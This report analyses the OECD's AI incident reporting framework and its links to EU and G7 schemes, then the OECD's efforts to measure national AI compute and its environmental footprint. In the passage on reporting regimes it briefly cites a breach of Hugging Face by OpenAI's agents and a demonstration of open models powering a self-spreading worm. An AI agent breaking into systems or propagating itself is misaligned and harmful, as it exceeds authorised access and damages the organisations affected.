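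Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose a more demanding system. They favour a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and set out standard components for mandatory reports, which they say should also inform the other two kinds. Under the OECD's approach, a bank's customer and the company that built the credit scorer must answer the same seven questions. That keeps the form manageable for the customer but requires little of the company. The OECD thanks Frase for contributing to its own framework.

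The OECD anticipated much of this criticism. It describes the framework as a data format, separate from the interface people use to report, and says the framework complements national law. Countries may make more criteria mandatory, and they may want additional guidelines for "specific actors with privileged access". The framework therefore allows a regulator to require developers to describe their training data while leaving that question optional for the public.

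This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the form requires too little information. But if each country makes different criteria mandatory, only the original seven answers are guaranteed to be in every report. Those don't include the date, country or industry, which are among the first things an analyst would need to compare incidents or remove duplicates.

A better form would also leave other problems unsolved. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. Its main example is a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require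 an independent investigation.

The OECD's decision to accept reports from anyone seems easier to justify for models that people run on their own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting because of the risks from open models and AI agents, and cites a University of Toronto demonstration that such models could power a self-spreading computer worm. A developer may never see what happens after somebody downloads its model, so a scheme that relies only on reports from large AI companies would miss many incidents involving downloaded models.

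### Who uses the framework

The OECD is the framework's most visible user. In its 2025 paper, it called for AIM to label news stories with the framework's criteria. The paper's summary of AIM listed no labels for business function, task or autonomy, so AIM probably added them as a result of that proposal, though this is inferred from the order of events.

There is little evidence of national use. The OECD encouraged national authorities to test the framework. Its policy database entry, OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), lists the framework as active and non-binding but mentions no national pilot. The entry dates from July 2025, so it would not show any pilot that began later.

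The link to the EU's AI Act is documented. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) states that this monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". The Commission repeated the aim when it opened a consultation on the draft in September 2025, in the notice European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). It also quotes the OECD's definitions of an incident and a serious incident. However, the draft guidance doesn't match the two schemes criterion by criterion, and they differ considerably:

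| | OECD framework | Article 73, as the draft explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | The provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider |
| What they report | Hazards and incidents of any severity | Serious incidents only |
| Deadline | None | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
| Investigation | Left to each country | The provider must investigate |

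The biased credit scorer would qualify under both. The European Commission lists credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods as a reportable violation of fundamental rights, and gives a lending model that uses postcodes as another example. The Commission would restrict such reports to large-scale interference with rights, so a regulator would need to know how widely the bank used the system and how many applicants it affected. The OECD's framework makes both criteria optional.

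Banks may not have to make such reports for some time. In June 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. Credit scoring is among the high-risk uses. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duty to report is in Article 73, in a different chapter, but it probably has little practical effect until those sections apply, because they contain the rules that define a high-risk system.

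The connection with the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is looser. In that voluntary scheme, run by the OECD, developers of advanced AI describe how they manage risks, whereas the common reporting framework covers events that have happened or could plausibly cause harm. In 2025 the OECD's list of future tasks included understanding how the two align. The Hiroshima scheme has since reached version 2.0, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Any closer connection is inferred from the OECD running both.

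Meanwhile, governments are building the separate schemes that the OECD hoped to preempt. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process. If that process uses different categories from the OECD's, somebody will have to match the two sets of records.

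## Computing power, which the classification left out (2021–2026)

Neither the classification's 37 criteria nor the 29 criteria for reporting an incident cover how much computing power an AI system uses. Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main ingredients of AI, along with data and algorithms. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) cites estimates that the computation needed to train modern machine-learning systems has grown by a factor of hundreds of thousands since 2012.

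Three of the classification's criteria relate to computing power, but none measures it. Dataset size is a poor guide because developers can train models of very different sizes on the same data. A criterion on central or federated learning records whether training happens in one place or on many local devices, but not how much computation it takes. As the OECD worded it, the criterion on well-being, society and the environment covers only the effects of a system's outputs. A user can therefore record that a system helps a factory save electricity, but not how much electricity the system itself consumes.

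The classification left out compute, but in slides introducing the draft, the OECD (2021) listed "Compute, data, technologies" among the national policies that the AI Principles recommend, separately from values such as transparency and accountability. This suggests that the OECD saw compute as something for governments to provide rather than as a property of a system, although no document gives that as the reason for leaving compute out.

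In its public consultation in June 2021, the OECD asked which criteria should be optional and whether people could apply them consistently, but asked nothing about compute. Chile's Ministry of Economy, Development and Tourism (2021) replied in *Comments from Ministry of Economy, Development and Tourism to OECD Framework* that it was unclear whether the draft took environmental impacts into account. The final version mentions the environment only in the criterion about outputs.

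On the page for a separate group on compute, the OECD wrote that data and algorithms had received significant attention "in policy circles at the OECD and beyond", while computing infrastructure had been "comparatively overlooked". The OECD created the group in late 2020, over a year before it published the classification, so the published framework cannot have prompted the work. It described the new group as complementing its three existing working groups, including the one on classification.

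### Three questions for a prime minister

The group began as a task force led by Keith Strier, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia. Strier told VentureBeat in early 2021 that a prime minister or president would want to know how much AI infrastructure their country had, how that compared with other countries, and whether it was enough. Karine Perset of the OECD said some governments were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". Jack Clark, who also co-chaired the classification group, compared the task to measuring electricity or oil.

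In *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, the group's founding note, Strier proposed a way to measure each country's compute, a tool for comparing countries, and a model for judging whether a country had enough. The note contains the clearest documented link to the classification, which was still a draft at the time. Strier wrote that "similarly to" the classification, the measurement framework should be a user-friendly tool for policymakers without technical training, and need not be exhaustive. The task force adopted the classification's style of presentation, but none of the five dimensions appears in the plan.

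Strier also described several problems the group would have to solve. It was unclear whether a data centre counted as domestic if a foreign company owned it, or if it was abroad but used by the country's researchers. Adding up the performance of different machines would require benchmarks that apply to all of them, and the common ones test performance only under narrow conditions. Strier suggested sorting machines into broad classes or combining several indicators into a score. The group would start with data centres and leave out phones, cars and other "edge" devices, even though Strier cited a prediction that 80% of AI compute would move to them.

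Strier's employer sells AI chips, so it stood to gain if governments decided they didn't have enough. The OECD partly balanced this by appointing co-chairs from the British government and, for a time, Japan's RIKEN research institute. Clark was also a co-chair. The task force became the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, which met every three to four weeks from April 2021.

### The environmental footprint

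The group's first major paper, the OECD's *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications*, came out during the COP27 climate summit in November 2022. It separates the direct effects of computing equipment from the indirect effects of what people do with AI.

Direct environmental effects arise from making, transporting, running and disposing of the equipment. The OECD found AI-specific indicators only for running it, and these mainly covered electricity use and greenhouse gas emissions. For the other stages, the available figures covered computing and communications equipment in general. Data on water use were especially scarce, since only a third to a half of data-centre operators compiled and reported them.

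Focusing on electricity can be misleading. As Meta bought more clean energy, its wider value chain, which includes equipment production, went from 44% of its emissions in 2017 to 99% in 2020. Such a company can report almost no emissions from running its data centres while still causing a lot of pollution through the hardware it buys.

The OECD also cited research showing that demand for computing in data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6% because equipment became more efficient. Data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for a fraction of that. The share could be much higher in individual countries, such as Ireland, where it was 11% of metered electricity in 2021. All of these figures predate the release of ChatGPT, two weeks after the paper, and the boom that followed, so they are weak evidence of AI's footprint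 in 2026.

Indirect effects can be good or bad. AI can help balance an electricity grid, but it can also help companies find oil or persuade shoppers to buy more. Efficiency gains can also backfire through "rebound effects", when people use more of a service because it has become cheaper. The OECD found that researchers had mostly described these effects without measuring them.

In one of the paper's examples, the AI company DeepMind reportedly cut energy use at a Google data centre by 30–40% with a system that controls cooling. The classification can record that saving because it comes from the system's outputs, but it has no place for the energy used to train and run the system. This comparison is an inference from the two texts. The paper mentions the classification's focus on people and the planet, and cautions that the life cycle of computing equipment is distinct from the classification's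 life cycle of an AI system, which runs from planning to operation.

The OECD called for agreed measurement standards, more data, and better ways to separate AI from other computing. It also wanted research on effects beyond the energy used and emissions produced by running equipment. Most of the existing analysis came from experts in rich countries, although the OECD expected emerging economies to suffer a disproportionate share of the damage.

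### The 2023 blueprint

The second paper, the blueprint, was meant to help governments answer Strier's three questions. It defines AI compute as "stacks" of hardware and software that can handle specialised AI work efficiently. A stack is a set of layers that work together, such as chips, memory, storage, networks and the software that runs on them. The definition includes a student's laptop as well as a supercomputer.

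The OECD organised the blueprint under three headings:

| Heading | What it covers | A question for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Supply and demand, now and in future | How much of the country's general-purpose compute could run AI? |
| Effectiveness | Skills, policy, research and access | Does the country have enough people who can use the equipment well? |
| Resilience | Security, sovereignty and sustainability | How much of the compute is subject to domestic law? |

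How much compute a country needs depends on what its government wants. A country that hopes to train the largest models needs a few very large machines, an approach the OECD calls "scaling up". One that mainly wants to train students and researchers can "scale out" with many small clusters, as Thailand and Indonesia have done in their universities.

The blueprint is more useful as a list of questions than as a measuring tool, because the group could not find a single unit for AI compute. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of countries. In November 2022, China had 162 of the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers and the United States had 127, but the American machines provided 44% of the list's total performance and the Chinese ones 11%. Japan, with about 6% of the machines, provided 13%. These figures are only a rough guide, because owners submit their machines voluntarily and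 the list doesn't show which ones are suited to AI.

The same equipment can also run AI one day and a weather forecast the next. A large cloud company, which the OECD doesn't name, estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI. About 40% of that went on platforms with ordinary processors, without the specialised chips usually associated with AI. A survey by the expert group suggests that many users don't know how much computing capacity they have for AI. Only 27% of the 118 respondents said they measured it, while another 22% used some metrics irregularly. The group aimed the survey at people who knew the subject, so organisations in general are probably even less likely to measure it.

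### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned part of the blueprint into a working method in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. They measured the public cloud, the computing power that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent to any customer. They chose it because cloud companies publish what they offer, whereas data on government and private facilities are often unavailable. The task force had originally planned to start with government machines and leave out the public cloud, according to a 2021 VentureBeat report.

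The method counts "cloud regions", the areas in which a provider groups its data centres. Researchers look up each region on the providers' websites, record which AI chips customers can rent there, and add up the results by country. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* presents the method as a way to put the blueprint into practice. According to the paper, the nine providers chosen account for over 70% of world spending on public cloud services.

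A smaller pilot in 2023 covered six providers and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, with 101 of those regions in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suitable for training advanced models. Four more had chips suitable only for running them, and the pilot found no public cloud AI compute in the rest. Those remaining countries may still have had national supercomputers, private clusters or smaller cloud providers.

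The OECD has since automated the work and moved to a smaller unit, the "availability zone", which contains one or more data centres. Software queries seven providers and sorts each zone by the best chip on offer:

| Tier | What the chips can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train, fine-tune and run models | Nvidia H100 |
| 2 | Fine-tune and run models | Nvidia A10 |
| 3 | Run models | Nvidia T4 |
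| 4 | None of these | Nvidia Tesla P100 |

Fine-tuning means adapting a model that somebody has already trained. Zones without any of these chips form a separate category.

The method's biggest weakness is that it records which chips are available but not how many. A zone with a handful of H100s is in the same tier as one with tens of thousands. The OECD also publishes the share of each country's zones in each tier, which can mislead. A country whose only zone is in tier 1 has a share of 100%, while a country with six of its ten zones in tier 1 has a share of 60%, despite having six times as many top-tier zones. The tiers are also coarse. Tier 1 includes both Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and its much more powerful B300. The published list puts Google's TPU v3 in both of the top two tiers.

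The method answers only part of Strier's second question. It can show which countries have particular kinds of chip, but not how much compute a country has or whether that is enough. It settles one of the note's definitional problems in practice by counting data centres by location, regardless of who owns them. Location affects jurisdiction and connection speed, but a company in a country with no AI chips can still rent them from a data centre abroad.

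By November 2026 the group had become the Expert Group on AI Compute. The OECD's older page, *AI Compute and the Environment*, described the group as collecting data on energy consumption with companies in the field. Its current page, *AI Compute*, omits that project and emphasises measuring and comparing national capacity, although it still mentions environmental impact. The OECD plans to add estimates of energy use and data-centre capacity to its cloud data, which would help fill in the missing quantities.

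### Countries and single systems

All of this work measures countries and their infrastructure, whereas the classification describes one system at a time. A national total cannot show how much compute a particular credit-scoring system or chatbot uses, because a data centre may run thousands of programs for different customers.

Information about individual systems would still help with the national estimates. In the blueprint, the OECD concluded that policymakers need to know more about how much compute AI systems need, and suggested asking how this varies by type of model, application and stage of the life cycle. The classification already has criteria for model type and application area. If it also had one for compute, officials could use completed profiles to estimate which kinds of system create the most demand. The OECD doesn't propose this, although the blueprint cites the classification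 on the stages of the AI life cycle.

Such a criterion would be feasible for some systems. The blueprint reproduces researchers' estimates of the compute used to train notable models as far back as 1952. But many companies would probably refuse to disclose their own figures, and one training run can support many applications. If a bank and a hospital used the same general-purpose model, counting its full training compute in both profiles would inflate the total. A workable criterion would also have to separate training from everyday use. Training a model takes far more computation than producing a single answer, but all the answers a system produces over its lifetime usually take more computation than its training did.

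The omission also affects incident reports. The 2025 reporting framework includes environmental harm among its types of harm, so a resident could report a data centre that had drained a local water supply to train a model. The resident could describe the damage in the free text, but the form has no field for compute, electricity or water. The resident might also be unable to name the AI system responsible, since the operator may be the only one who knows which programs were running.
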